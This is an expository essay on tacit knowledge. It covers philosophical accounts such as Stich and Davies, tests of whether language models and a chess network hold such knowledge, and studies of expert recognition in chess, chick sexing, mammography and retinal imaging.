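Some skilled people describe what they do incorrectly. When ball players catch a ball, their eyes repeatedly jump ahead of it, but they believe they watch it the whole time. If knowing how to catch includes knowing that these jumps help, the players must believe something they would deny. One intellectualist reply uses a thin notion of belief, in which believing something means, roughly, being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. In this thin sense, players who reliably catch the ball by this method believe that the method works.

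In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), the philosopher Stephen Stich instead kept the ordinary notion of belief and introduced the term "subdoxastic", from the Greek word for belief, for states that help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves. They differ from beliefs in that people aren't aware of them and they don't combine freely with what people believe.

In grammar, for example, many English speakers accept "Who do you wanna beat?" but reject "Who do you wanna win?", and few can say why. Suppose that a state in the brain stores the rule responsible, and that a linguist who speaks English comes to believe that if English has this rule, her colleague's theory is false. If the stored rule were one of her beliefs, she could conclude at once that the theory is false. Instead, she has to discover the rule by studying sentences, as a foreign linguist would. The state guides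 her judgements about sentences, but she can't use it in the rest of her reasoning.

Lack of awareness alone is a weaker test than unavailability. A person may not think of a friend's telephone number all day and still believe that it ends in 7, because she can recall the belief when she needs it. The linguist cannot access her state even when it would settle her question.

### Davies's conditions

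Willard Van Orman Quine had already pointed out that many different sets of hidden rules of this kind can fit the same behaviour. If the speaker can't say which set she follows, it is unclear what makes one of them hers.

In 1990, Martin Davies defined tacit knowledge in terms of causes inside the system. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* places his notion between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and looks it up, as some older AI programs did. It conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule. A network that tells cats from dogs may conform both to a rule about pointed ears and to a rule about slitted pupils, whichever it actually uses. Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense also requires the system's internal causes to have the same pattern as the rule, even though the rule is not written down anywhere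 inside it.

Budding explains his three conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". *Semantic description* requires that the inputs and outputs mean something, which sentences and city names do. *Causal systematicity*, the main condition, requires that a common internal component produce the answer for all inputs that share a pattern of meaning, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". *Syntactic structure* requires these inputs to share some property that makes the network send them to that component. Syntax here means the physical properties of an input that determine what it causes, not its grammar.

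These conditions give Quine an answer that researchers can test. Suppose one network handles three Eiffel Tower sentences through a single component, and another has memorised each sentence separately. Both always answer "Paris". If researchers alter the component in the systematic network, all three answers change, whereas altering one link in the memorising network changes only one.

Davies thought that neural networks of the relevant kind would fail the condition of syntactic structure. They represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with context, so "coffee" has a different pattern in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee". Because no property is common to all coffee inputs, nothing guarantees that they engage the same component, and the networks also lack causal systematicity.

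A person can meet Davies's conditions whether or not they can describe the rule. His notion of tacit knowledge therefore differs from Polanyi's, which by definition goes beyond what the person can tell. Some philosophers doubt that Davies's states count as knowledge, since a speaker can have one without possessing the concepts needed to state the rule. Budding sets that dispute aside and asks only whether language models have the causal structure that Davies's conditions require.

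### Budding's case for language models

Budding argues that Davies's third condition is too strict. A language model converts words into lists of numbers called embeddings, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She proposes that it is enough for inputs with similar meanings to have similar embeddings, because the model can then detect the similarity and process the inputs in the same way.

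This plausibly describes how such models often behave, but closeness is weaker than what Davies wanted. It comes in degrees, and the Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are also alike, as famous monuments in European capitals. Closeness alone doesn't explain what sends one towards "Paris" and the other towards "Berlin". Budding concedes that researchers can't easily confirm that similar inputs follow identical pathways, so her case rests mostly on what happens when researchers intervene.

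The experiment she uses comes from Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind SAEVerbalizer. They corrupted a model's activations until it gave wrong answers, then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. The results pointed to certain modules in the middle layers. They suggested that such a module works as a memory that links two lists of numbers. The first, the key, stands for the subject, and it calls up the second, the value, which carries facts about that subject. They then changed a module's weights so that the key for "Eiffel Tower" called up a value chosen to produce "Rome".

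Edits like this carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. In another example, a model edited to place the tower in Berlin wrote that a visitor walking there would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Budding concludes that the module behaves like one of Davies's common causes. She calls the evidence "compelling" but preliminary, and notes that the edits sometimes failed to generalise or changed unrelated answers, though she gives no figures for how often.

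The arithmetic of such an edit suggests a reason for more caution. Treat the module as a matrix $W$ that turns a key $\mathbf{k}$ into a value $W\mathbf{k}$. The simplest change that makes the same key produce a new value $\mathbf{v}^*$ is

$$W' = W + \frac{(\mathbf{v}^* - W\mathbf{k})\,\mathbf{k}^\top}{\mathbf{k}^\top\mathbf{k}}.$$

For any other input $\mathbf{x}$, the output shifts by the same amount multiplied by $(\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{x})/(\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{k})$. If that ratio is 0.9, the input receives 90% of the change, and an input at right angles to the key receives none. (The published method adds a correction to protect other stored facts.)

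The researchers made the edit at the last word of the subject's name, "Tower". Paraphrases that contain the same name will tend to produce similar keys at that word, so the edit should carry over to them. It could carry over even if the old value had contributed little to the answer "Paris", because the researchers chose the new value to force the answer "Rome". A successful edit thus shows that many sentences *can* be steered from one place, but not that they had a common cause before the edit, which Davies's condition requires.

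Budding also reports a supporting finding by Peter Hase and colleagues (2023), who repeated the experiment and found that edits in other locations worked about as well as edits where the tracing had located the fact. The fact might be stored across several layers, which could still be a common cause, though a more spread-out one. But the success of an edit can't show where the fact is stored. A more direct test would be to disable the suspected component and check whether the model loses the fact in every phrasing and loses nothing else.

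Even a successful test of this kind would concern a fact that can be put into words. The model's output does so when it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and an observer can label the component responsible just as easily. Budding distinguishes a stronger kind of tacit knowledge, in which a structure guides behaviour but has no description in terms of meaning, even in principle. She adds that whether a description exists depends partly on the observer's vocabulary, since a structure that everyday words don't fit may have a technical description. Her main example is not of this stronger kind, so although it supports the claim that language models may have Davies's tacit knowledge, it is no evidence that they have knowledge nobody can describe.

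### A network that plays chess

Suppose a network receives chess positions and returns strong moves, but cannot produce sentences. It often finds the back-rank mate, in which a rook or queen attacks a king trapped on its home row behind its own pawns.

Ryle would judge a chess network by its play. If it finds the mate against a trapped king in unfamiliar positions, and doesn't try it when a defending piece can block the attack, it shows what he counted as knowing how in a person. He would not add that the network "implicitly" knows a maxim about trapped kings. When philosophers said the same of untheoretical chess players, he called it a "shuffle", because a stupid player could hold the same maxim and still play badly.

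Stanley and Williamson require more of the network, which would have to know, of some way of playing, that it is a way for it to give mate. It might qualify on the thin notion of belief, if it makes sense to credit it with a desire to win. A further obstacle is that both sides of the debate largely accept that knowing how to do something goes with being able to do it intentionally. In an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, Susie smokes to annoy Joe, who doesn't mind the smoke but hates the way she unknowingly taps the packet, so she can annoy him without knowing how to. If the network has no intentions, then on this account it has an ability but no knowledge how.

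Stich's term "subdoxastic" fits this network badly. A subdoxastic state is closed off from a creature's beliefs, and a network that only plays chess may have no beliefs. The term would suit a language model that plays chess and discusses it, if the state that produces its mating moves did not influence its descriptions of them.

On Davies's account, whether a network has tacit knowledge depends on its internal structure, so its behaviour alone cannot settle the question. One network might recognise every back-rank mate through a single component. Another might have hundreds of separate responses, such as one for a king in the corner and another for a king one square along. The two could play identical moves, and Ryle would call them equally skilled. But damage to the single component would make the first network miss all these mates, while damage to one response would make the second miss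 only a few. If the positions also share an internal property that triggers the component, the first network has Davies's tacit knowledge of the pattern, and the second merely conforms to it. This would be true even if no chess player had ever named the pattern.

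## Expert recognition in chess, medicine and perception

A strong chess player often sees a good move within seconds, and a radiologist may sense that an X-ray looks bad before finding anything wrong in it. Psychologists have been testing such judgements since the 1940s. For some skills they have found a cue that a beginner can use after reading about it for a minute, and for others they have shown only that experts are responding to something, without identifying what it is.

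### What chess masters remember

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a strong chess player, asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters chose better moves than good players did, although they did not look much further ahead or consider many more moves. A memory test separated the groups more clearly. De Groot showed players a position from a real game for a few seconds, took it away and asked them to rebuild it. The masters put back almost all the pieces, and his weakest players about half.

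William Chase and Herbert Simon ran the test again in 1973 with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After five seconds with a position of about 25 pieces, the master placed roughly 16 correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. As a control, Chase and Simon then arranged the pieces at random. All three players now placed only a few correctly, and the master did no better than the beginner. His advantage therefore depended on the pieces standing as they do in real games, rather than on a better memory overall.

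Chase and Simon proposed that masters remember groups of pieces, which they called chunks. A beginner sees a castled king with its rook and three pawns as five separate pieces, while a master sees one familiar group. Suppose both can hold four items in mind. If each item is a single piece for the beginner and a group of four for the master, the beginner will remember 4 pieces and the master 16. To find the boundaries between chunks, Chase and Simon timed the players as they rebuilt a position. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other were usually related on the board. For example, one defended the other, or they stood side by side. Simon and a colleague later used a computer simulation to estimate that a master knows tens of thousands of such patterns.

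In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon corrected the result for random boards. They reviewed later experiments and found that strong players usually keep a small advantage even there. Chase and Simon tested only three players, so they could easily have missed it. The advantage is consistent with the theory, because a random board will contain a few familiar groups by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will spot more of them.

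Simon built a general account of intuition on these results. A cue in the situation brings up information the expert has stored, and that information contains the answer. He wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". On this account, a master who sees the right move at once is like someone who sees a friend across the street and knows her name, and neither has any access to how the answer came to mind.

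The recall experiments show that masters store patterns, but not that these patterns suggest moves, which is the part of the theory that would explain good play. A master might also remember a position well because he has understood it. And the theory describes the kind of thing a master knows without listing any of it. A player can describe a single pattern, such as the back-rank mate, but nobody has written out all the tens of thousands. People can likewise explain each case of queue etiquette but cannot produce the complete list.

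### A chess network without search

Human masters calculate as well as recognise, so their play doesn't show how far recognition alone could go. A better test is a network that Anian Ruoss and colleagues built in 2024, which Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined from the inside. Most chess programs try out huge numbers of continuations. This one is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It receives the position as a string of characters and rates moves in one pass through 18 layers, without playing out any replies. Lomasov and colleagues give its strength as 2750 on the Elo scale that chess players use, which is grandmaster level. (One pass may still involve some calculation. Other researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside a different chess network.)

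The network plays much worse at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start and otherwise keeps almost all the rules. Lomasov and colleagues, citing earlier work rather than their own measurements, say its strength falls towards amateur level. This differs from a chess master's failure to remember a random board, because a random board makes no sense to anyone, while human grandmasters play Chess960 well. They can calculate when they don't recognise a pattern. The network has only what it learned from ordinary chess, so its decline is consistent with the idea that it plays mostly by recognition. The decline could also reflect a simpler difficulty with inputs unlike any in its training.

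Lomasov and colleagues then asked whether human chess concepts appear in the network's activations. They chose six, including control of the centre and the knight outpost, which is a knight planted on an advanced square where enemy pawns can't easily drive it off. They took positions from a collection of 1,500 that experts had sorted by concept. For a given layer, let $\mathbf{r}^+$ be the activations for a position with the concept and $\mathbf{r}^-$ the activations for one without it. Their most successful method looks for a direction $\mathbf{v}$ along which the first position scores higher than the second, by minimising

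$$\lambda\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\max\left(0,\ \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{r}_i^- - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{r}_i^+\right).$$

The sum runs over $B$ pairs of positions and adds a penalty whenever the wrong position in a pair scores higher. The first term pushes most entries of $\mathbf{v}$ to zero, so the direction uses few neurons. Researchers used a similar method to extract AlphaZero's concepts for grandmasters.

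On ordinary chess, the accuracy of this method ranged from 77% for control of the centre to 86% for pawn play in the centre, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was highest in the early layers and fell to between 50% and 65% for most concepts by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues also had experts label 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept, and tested the directions from ordinary chess on them. Accuracy on these positions was between 71% and 77%. They describe the loss as 10–20%, but the differences in their table range from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points across three methods. The loss is modest given that the network's play has reportedly collapsed.

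Lomasov and colleagues show that six human concepts are fairly easy to read early in the network and hard to read late. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations, but their results don't establish that. The early layers are close to the raw board, which contains everything needed to work out whether a knight has an outpost. A comparison with an untrained network would show how much the training contributed, but they don't make one. The late layers have to produce a rating for a move. They may have already used the concept and no longer need it, or they may hold it in a form that a single direction can't pick up. The study leaves open what the late layers represent instead, and whether it can be described.

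### The bead on a day-old chick

With chick sexing, researchers came much closer to stating what experts see. Egg producers want to remove the males within hours of hatching, weeks before they grow combs. The sexer holds the chick in one hand, squeezes out its droppings and spreads open the vent to expose a bead about the size of a pin head. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, report that professionals sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy and look at each for about half a second. The five professionals they interviewed estimated their best accuracy at 99.4% on average. They said they had needed two or three months to reach 95% and two to six years to reach their best. These estimates are fairly credible, because hatcheries paid for each correctly sorted bird and kept careful records.

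Irving Biederman found pictures of male and female chicks' beads in a textbook and tried occasionally for almost two decades, without success, to work out how they differed. Then he and Margaret Shiffrar watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they found a simple difference in shape. The male bead bulges outwards, and the female bead is flat or curves inwards. They sketched the contrast, and Carlson agreed that it separated the sexes.

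They tested the rule on 36 students and faculty members with no experience of chicks. Everyone first judged 18 pictures, nine of each sex. Half then spent about a minute reading a single sheet with instructions to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look at the swelling between or just above their ends. A swelling like a ball or a watermelon meant a male, and one that was flattish or pointed like an upside-down pine tree meant a female. Then they judged the pictures again in a different order.

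The novices got 60.5% right before the instruction and 84% afterwards. Those who took the test twice without reading the sheet went from 59% to 54%, so the improvement did not come from practice. The five professionals, who had worked full-time for 24 years on average, got 72%.

After the instruction, the novices also largely misjudged the same pictures as the professionals. Biederman and Shiffrar calculated the share of people in each group who judged each picture correctly. The correlation between the novices' and professionals' shares rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 afterwards.

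A minute's reading did not make the novices expert chick sexers, however. The pictures came from a 1941 article meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and they leave out much of the information a sexer normally has. A sexer with a live chick can press and release the bead and watch its shape change. In one photograph, the angle makes an inward-curving bead appear to bulge, and all five professionals got it wrong. Weighting the pictures by how common each type is raises the professionals' score to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%. Both scores are still well below what professionals achieve at work, and the novices had no need to hurry.

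A further weakness, which Biederman and Shiffrar don't discuss, is that they tested the rule on the same 18 pictures they had studied to find it. The rule may do worse on new pictures, but they couldn't check this because, as far as they knew, no other such pictures existed.

One hatchery in the 1960s paid chick sexers 1 cent for each correct bird and deducted 35 cents for each error, so they had to be right more than 97.2% of the time (35 out of 36) to earn anything. On 1,000 chicks, a sexer with 99.4% accuracy would earn about $7.84, while someone with the novices' weighted score of 89.8% would owe the hatchery about $26.72.

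A cue that works also need not be the one experts use. The correlation of 0.82 is good evidence that novices and professionals were responding to something similar, but a picture with a misleading shape would probably mislead anyone who relied on shape at all. The professionals said they looked at the bead and matched it against many "types", which one of them numbered at 45 for each sex. Biederman and Shiffrar think the bulge is enough in common cases, and that sexers spend their later years learning rare types in which it isn't apparent.

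### Why the cue is hard to notice

In *The art of chicken sexing* (2002), Horsey argues that the chick sexer's skill is not unusual. People also recognise chairs and tigers quickly and accurately, without being able to observe themselves doing it or say how they do it. The puzzle is why everyone learns to recognise tigers but almost nobody learns to sex chicks without training.

His answer is attention. People pick up predictive cues automatically if they meet enough examples, but experiments on learning without awareness suggest that they do so only for things they attend to. Horsey proposes that an inborn tendency directs attention to the right places on faces and animals. Nothing draws attention to the bead, so a teacher has to point it out, and the student then learns from thousands of chicks. Horsey points out that people farmed poultry for millennia before Japanese researchers found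 the difference in the 1920s. That is weak evidence, since farmers who didn't open the vent couldn't have seen the bead. Biederman is a better example, because he had pictures of the bead for two decades without knowing to look at it.

Horsey also holds that experts rely on separate cues even when they seem to take in the whole at once. Bird-watchers, for instance, identify distant birds by a general impression they call "jizz". His main evidence comes from reading. Most people feel they recognise whole words at a glance, but readers asked whether "rows" is a flower often said yes, so they must have been turning the letters into sounds without noticing. This shows that a judgement can feel whole and still depend on parts, but not that all such judgements do. Words are especially favourable to his view because they consist of separate letters.

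If Horsey is right about attention, the cue in the training manual may differ from the one the expert ends up using. The teacher's words get the learner to look at the bead, but the learner could then pick up more from a million beads than the teacher described.

### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists who read mammograms (breast X-rays) sometimes say they know an image is bad as soon as it comes up. Evans, Georgian-Smith and colleagues (2013) tested this in *The Gist of the Abnormal*. They showed 55 radiologists each image for between a quarter of a second and two seconds and asked them to rate how abnormal it looked. Half of the images contained subtle signs of cancer. The radiologists did clearly better than chance, even at a quarter of a second, but people without medical training did not.

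The researchers measured performance by $d'$ ("d-prime"), which compares how often people call an abnormal image abnormal (the hit rate $H$) with how often they say the same of a normal one (the false alarm rate $F$):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0. A radiologist who flags 69% of the abnormal images and 31% of the normal ones has a $d'$ of about 1, which is roughly what the 2013 study found. Expert radiologists reach 2.5 to 3 when they have as much time as they need.

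After each glimpse, some of the radiologists clicked on an outline of the breasts to show where the abnormality was, but they did no better than random clicking. They seemed to be responding to the image as a whole.

Evans, Haygood and colleagues ran four further experiments with 49 radiologists to find out what the signal was (*A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, 2016). One of the researchers told the Boston radio station WBUR (2016) that the radiologists got about 75% right.

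Symmetry between the breasts may help radiologists, since a tumour in one makes the two look different, but they don't need it. When the researchers paired images of breasts from two different women, which spoils the symmetry whether or not there is a tumour, performance ($d'$) fell from 1.14 to 0.66 but stayed above chance. With a single breast on the screen, and so nothing to compare it with, $d'$ was 1.16.

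Another experiment removed either the fine detail or the coarse shapes from each image. Radiologists did about as well with only the fine detail as with the full image (0.97 against 1.06), but scored just 0.26 with only the coarse shapes. So the signal lies mostly in fine texture. This is surprising because people usually get the gist of an ordinary scene from its coarse shapes.

Some of the single images showed the breast *opposite* the one with the tumour, with no visible sign of disease. Surprisingly, radiologists could still tell these from the breasts of healthy women, with a $d'$ of 0.59. In the last experiment, they saw only square patches about an eighth of a breast in size. Their $d'$ was 1.47 for patches with a tumour, 0.33 for tumour-free patches from the diseased breast, and 0.40 for patches from the opposite breast.

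These small values could add up. If several cues are independent and a person combines them perfectly, the total is

$$d'_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{d_1'^2 + d_2'^2 + \dots + d_n'^2}.$$

For eight patches at 0.40, the formula predicts 1.13. Evans and colleagues conclude that a weak signal all over the breast is enough to explain how well radiologists do with whole images. But for the opposite breast, radiologists scored only 0.59 on the whole image, about half of what the formula predicts. Either the patches contain largely the same information, or radiologists can't take in all of them in half a second.

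One rival explanation is that the radiologists were responding to breast density, the proportion of dense tissue, which is a known risk factor for cancer. Evans and colleagues had two other radiologists rate the density of every image. For several of the weaker results, including those for the opposite breast, someone who called dense breasts abnormal would have done about as well as the radiologists. The researchers reply that abnormality and density ratings were almost uncorrelated, and that density did not distinguish abnormal from normal in the small patches, where radiologists still beat chance. This reply is fairly convincing, though they concede that a larger experiment, with the same people rating both, might find a connection.

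Later studies have confirmed that the impression exists. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 radiologists earlier mammograms from women who later developed cancer. Doctors had reported these mammograms as normal, but the study found that the radiologists' first impressions carried a signal of the cancer even before any overt signs. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (2021) reports no dramatic difference in this kind of first impression between half a second and unlimited viewing time, so a short glimpse has no special advantage.

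Radiologists' first impressions are also inconsistent. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same half-second images on two occasions. Only 13 reached the minimum standard for consistency, which was 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement between different radiologists was poor, at 0.31. If they all respond to the same cue, their responses are very noisy. They might instead have learned somewhat different cues over their different careers.

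Nobody has yet told a trainee what to look for. Evans and colleagues can say that the signal is fine-grained, widespread and apparently not density, but a person couldn't use that description to judge an image. A formula may come before a description that a trainee could use. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* reports that measurements a computer takes across the whole image can predict the radiologist's initial reaction. A formula based on them would be an outside description, much like the one Chang and Tsao gave for face neurons, and would be just as little use to the person with the skill.

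### Sex in a photograph of the retina

Experts in the mammogram studies had a skill they couldn't explain, but no expert could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Eye doctors look at such photographs every day, and they knew of no feature in them that distinguishes men from women. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained a network on a very large collection of these photographs, mainly to predict the risk of heart disease, and found that it could also identify the patient's sex. Its area under the curve was 0.97, which means that, given one random photograph from a man and one from a woman, it would rate the man's as more male 97% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

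Other groups soon confirmed that retinal photographs contain information about a patient's sex, though with lower scores. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) reports 86.5% accuracy on photographs from the same source as the training data and 78.6% on photographs from a different clinic. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an area under the curve of 0.80 for a mixed population of patients.

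Doctors offered many guesses about the cue, and Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) list some of them in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*. For example, the blood vessels might run differently, or the optic nerve might be thicker. Dieck and colleagues trained their own network, which reached 82.9%, and used it to test another idea. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might leave a patchy pattern in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and therefore no such pattern. If the network relied on the pattern, it should have classified them as men, but it classified 33 of 36 as women.

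To find out where the information was, the researchers slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded how the network's score changed. The score changed most when the square covered the area around the optic disc, where the nerve and blood vessels enter the eye. The researchers then looked through hundreds of photographs the network had classified correctly and with high confidence, and noticed that the angle between certain blood vessels tended to differ between the sexes. Yamashita's group had already found differences in vessel angles by measuring features that doctors knew about.

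Dieck and colleagues then tried to teach the cue to people. Their online quiz had a tutorial on the vessel angles, 50 practice photographs with immediate feedback and 50 test photographs without feedback. The 210 people who completed it averaged 54% correct, only two photographs in 50 better than chance. Eye doctors did no better than anyone else, and the best participants reached about 70%.

After a minute of reading, Biederman and Shiffrar's novices sexed chicks from pictures more accurately than professionals did, and they made errors on the same pictures. In the retina quiz, by contrast, people scored almost 30 points below the network, and Dieck and colleagues found no significant relation between the photographs that people got right with confidence and those that the network did. The vessel angle does differ between men and women, but it can't be most of what the network uses to tell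 them apart.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, searched more systematically. They point out that Yamashita's group tested about 40 measurements on the same photographs without correcting for chance results. At the usual threshold, one test in 20 looks significant by chance, so about two of the 40 would be expected to do so even if men and women had identical eyes. Delavari and colleagues used the network only as a source of ideas. They trained it, studied images of what it responded to and listed every sex difference these suggested. They then tested the ideas on 100 new photographs, and those that held up on another 400.

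Five differences passed. In men, the area around the optic disc is darker, the network of blood vessels has more branches, more branching points and a greater total length, and the vessels cover more of one quarter of the retina. But the differences are small. Delavari and colleagues divide the gap between the averages by the spread within each sex, which gives the same kind of quantity as $d'$, and the values run from 0.19 to 0.30. A person who could measure the best of the five perfectly, and used nothing else, would identify the sex correctly about 56% of the time. Putting all five into the formula above gives a $d'$ of 0.55, or about 61% correct, and even that is too high because three of the five describe the same network of vessels.

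*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), the published version of the work, also reports training 26 ophthalmologists to use the new features. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than a group of 31 non-experts. Afterwards they improved significantly, with an effect size of 2.63. The effect size measures the gain relative to how much scores varied, so although 2.63 is much larger than 0.30, it doesn't show how many photographs they got right. If scores typically differed by 4 percentage points, a gain of about 10 points would produce it. The experiment shows that doctors can learn something from the network, but not that they learned most of what it detects.

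### Strong cues and many weak ones

The cases fall into three groups, according to how far anyone has got in stating the cue.

| Skill | What researchers can state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chick sexing | The male bead bulges, the female bead is flat or curves inwards | Cue found and stated, at least for common types |
| Chess masters' recall | Single patterns, but no complete list | Advantage measured, patterns mostly unstated |
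| First impression of a mammogram | Fine texture across the whole breast | Signal measured, cue not stated |
| Chess network without search | Six human concepts, readable mainly in early layers | Open |
| Sex from retinal photographs | Several weak differences in vessels and colour | Open, because the stated cues explain little of the network's accuracy |

How immediate a judgement feels is weak evidence of whether its cues can be written down. Chick sexers and radiologists both decided in about half a second, but only the sexers' cue could be explained on a single sheet of paper.

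The number and strength of the cues probably matter more. The bead offers one strong contrast in one place, which Biederman and Shiffrar could point to. The network that Dieck and colleagues trained is right 82.9% of the time, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.9. If it combined independent cues with a $d'$ of 0.25 each, about the size that Delavari and colleagues found, it would need 58 of them. Even if researchers named and measured every cue, a doctor could not add up 58 slight differences by eye, so the list, like the bicycle rule, would be correct but would not help the doctor.

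It is also possible that the retina contains a strong cue that nobody has noticed. Dieck and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining features are unknown or even inconceivable to people. But failing to find a cue is poor evidence for that, because Biederman looked at the bead for almost twenty years before someone told him where it was.

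## What experts can say about their own skills

When researchers asked him to, the veteran chick sexer Heimer Carlson could circle the part of the picture that mattered. An expert who has never explained a skill may not have been asked the right question. Other people readily give wrong explanations of what they do. Describing a memory also sometimes seems to make it harder to use. Better questions can recover what an expert left out, but they can't correct a wrong explanation that the expert sincerely believes.

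### Steps that experts leave out

Surgeons traditionally learn by watching a master operate and gradually taking over, a method that depends on the master's explanations. According to *Creation of a universal language for surgical procedures using the step‐by‐step framework*, expert surgeons unintentionally leave out critical information because it has become obvious to them. For example, a surgeon may tell a trainee to clamp an artery without saying how she chose the spot or what would have made her stop.

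To count what experts leave out when they describe a procedure, researchers need a full list of what it requires. They can build one by questioning several experts in detail and pooling the answers. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* reports that medical experts typically leave out about 70% of the critical decisions when they describe a procedure to novices. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* reports that clinical teachers recall about 30% and may fill the gaps with faulty assumptions. Both are reviews, and their matching figures may come from the same research. The percentage also depends on what the list includes. If a surgeon never makes one of the listed checks, she hasn't omitted part of her own procedure by not mentioning it.

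Cognitive task analysis, a set of methods that use structured interviews and observation, can recover some of the steps and cues that experts leave unsaid. In one assessment of surgical teaching, experts described 22% more steps on average when researchers prompted them this way. Suppose a procedure requires 40 decisions and a surgeon mentions 12. If prompting increased the number of decisions she mentioned by the same 22%, she would mention about 15 and still leave out 25.

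Learners benefit from the extra detail. The neonatal review cites a meta-analysis that found an effect size of 0.871 for teaching based on cognitive task analysis. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner taught this way would outperform about 81% of those taught by other methods. Some of that gain may come from the course being well organised rather than from the detail added by the interviews.

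The best-known success concerns nurses who care for newborn babies in intensive care. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how some of these nurses could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) asked them about specific babies instead of general rules, and identified a range of cues and patterns. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme.

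Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, did similar work on necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of newborns, and again obtained knowledge missing from nursing textbooks.

With help, these nurses could describe more of what they knew than they had at first. It is less certain that the signs they named were the ones that had alerted them. An interviewer who keeps asking will usually get an answer, and people can give plausible answers about themselves without knowing the truth. Agreement from a second hospital shows that experienced nurses share certain beliefs about infection. To find out whether those beliefs describe their judgements, researchers would have to vary the signs and see whether the judgements changed.

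### Explanations that people make up

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people can be unaware of what influences their choices. In one experiment, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

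In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions that seemed unrelated. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across several questions, the word pairs raised the share of expected answers from about 10% to about 20%. The students rarely mentioned the words when they explained their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

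Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour and instead work out a sensible reason for it. They reported that people who had only heard a description of an experiment tended to suggest the same reasons as the participants, so on this view a self-report may be no more accurate than a stranger's guess.

Some students may have been right to explain their answer by saying "It's the best-known detergent." If 10% of students would have given the expected answer anyway, the word pair made no difference for about half of those who gave it. The experiment shows that the words influenced the group, but neither the researchers nor the students could tell which individuals they had influenced. Choosing stockings or naming a detergent also takes no expertise. A better test would use a practised skill for which researchers know the cue.

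### How people think they catch a ball

Catching a ball nearly fits that description. In *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) asked people how they decide whether to run forward, run back or stay put when a ball comes straight towards them. Earlier research had found that catchers rely on the angle of gaze, which is how far above the horizontal they look to follow the ball.

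Suppose the ball starts at the height of the catcher's eyes, moves horizontally at speed $u$ and will reach the eyes after time $T$. Without air resistance, its height above eye level at time $t$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}gt(T-t)$, and it still has a horizontal distance of $u(T-t)$ to travel. The ratio of the two is the tangent of the angle of gaze $\alpha$:

$$\tan\alpha = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}gt(T-t)}{u(T-t)} = \frac{gt}{2u}.$$

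The tangent of the catcher's gaze angle increases at a steady rate until the ball arrives. For a ball that covers 8 metres in 1.2 seconds, the angle is 12.4 degrees after 0.3 seconds, 23.8 after 0.6, 33.5 after 0.9 and 41.4 after 1.2. The ball starts to fall after 0.6 seconds, but the catcher's gaze keeps rising, by a little less in each interval.

If the ball is going to land short of the catcher, the angle of the catcher's gaze starts to fall before the ball arrives. If it is going overhead, the angle rises faster and faster. Catchers run so that the angle keeps rising at a slowing rate, which brings them to the right place at the same time as the ball without their having to work out where it will land.

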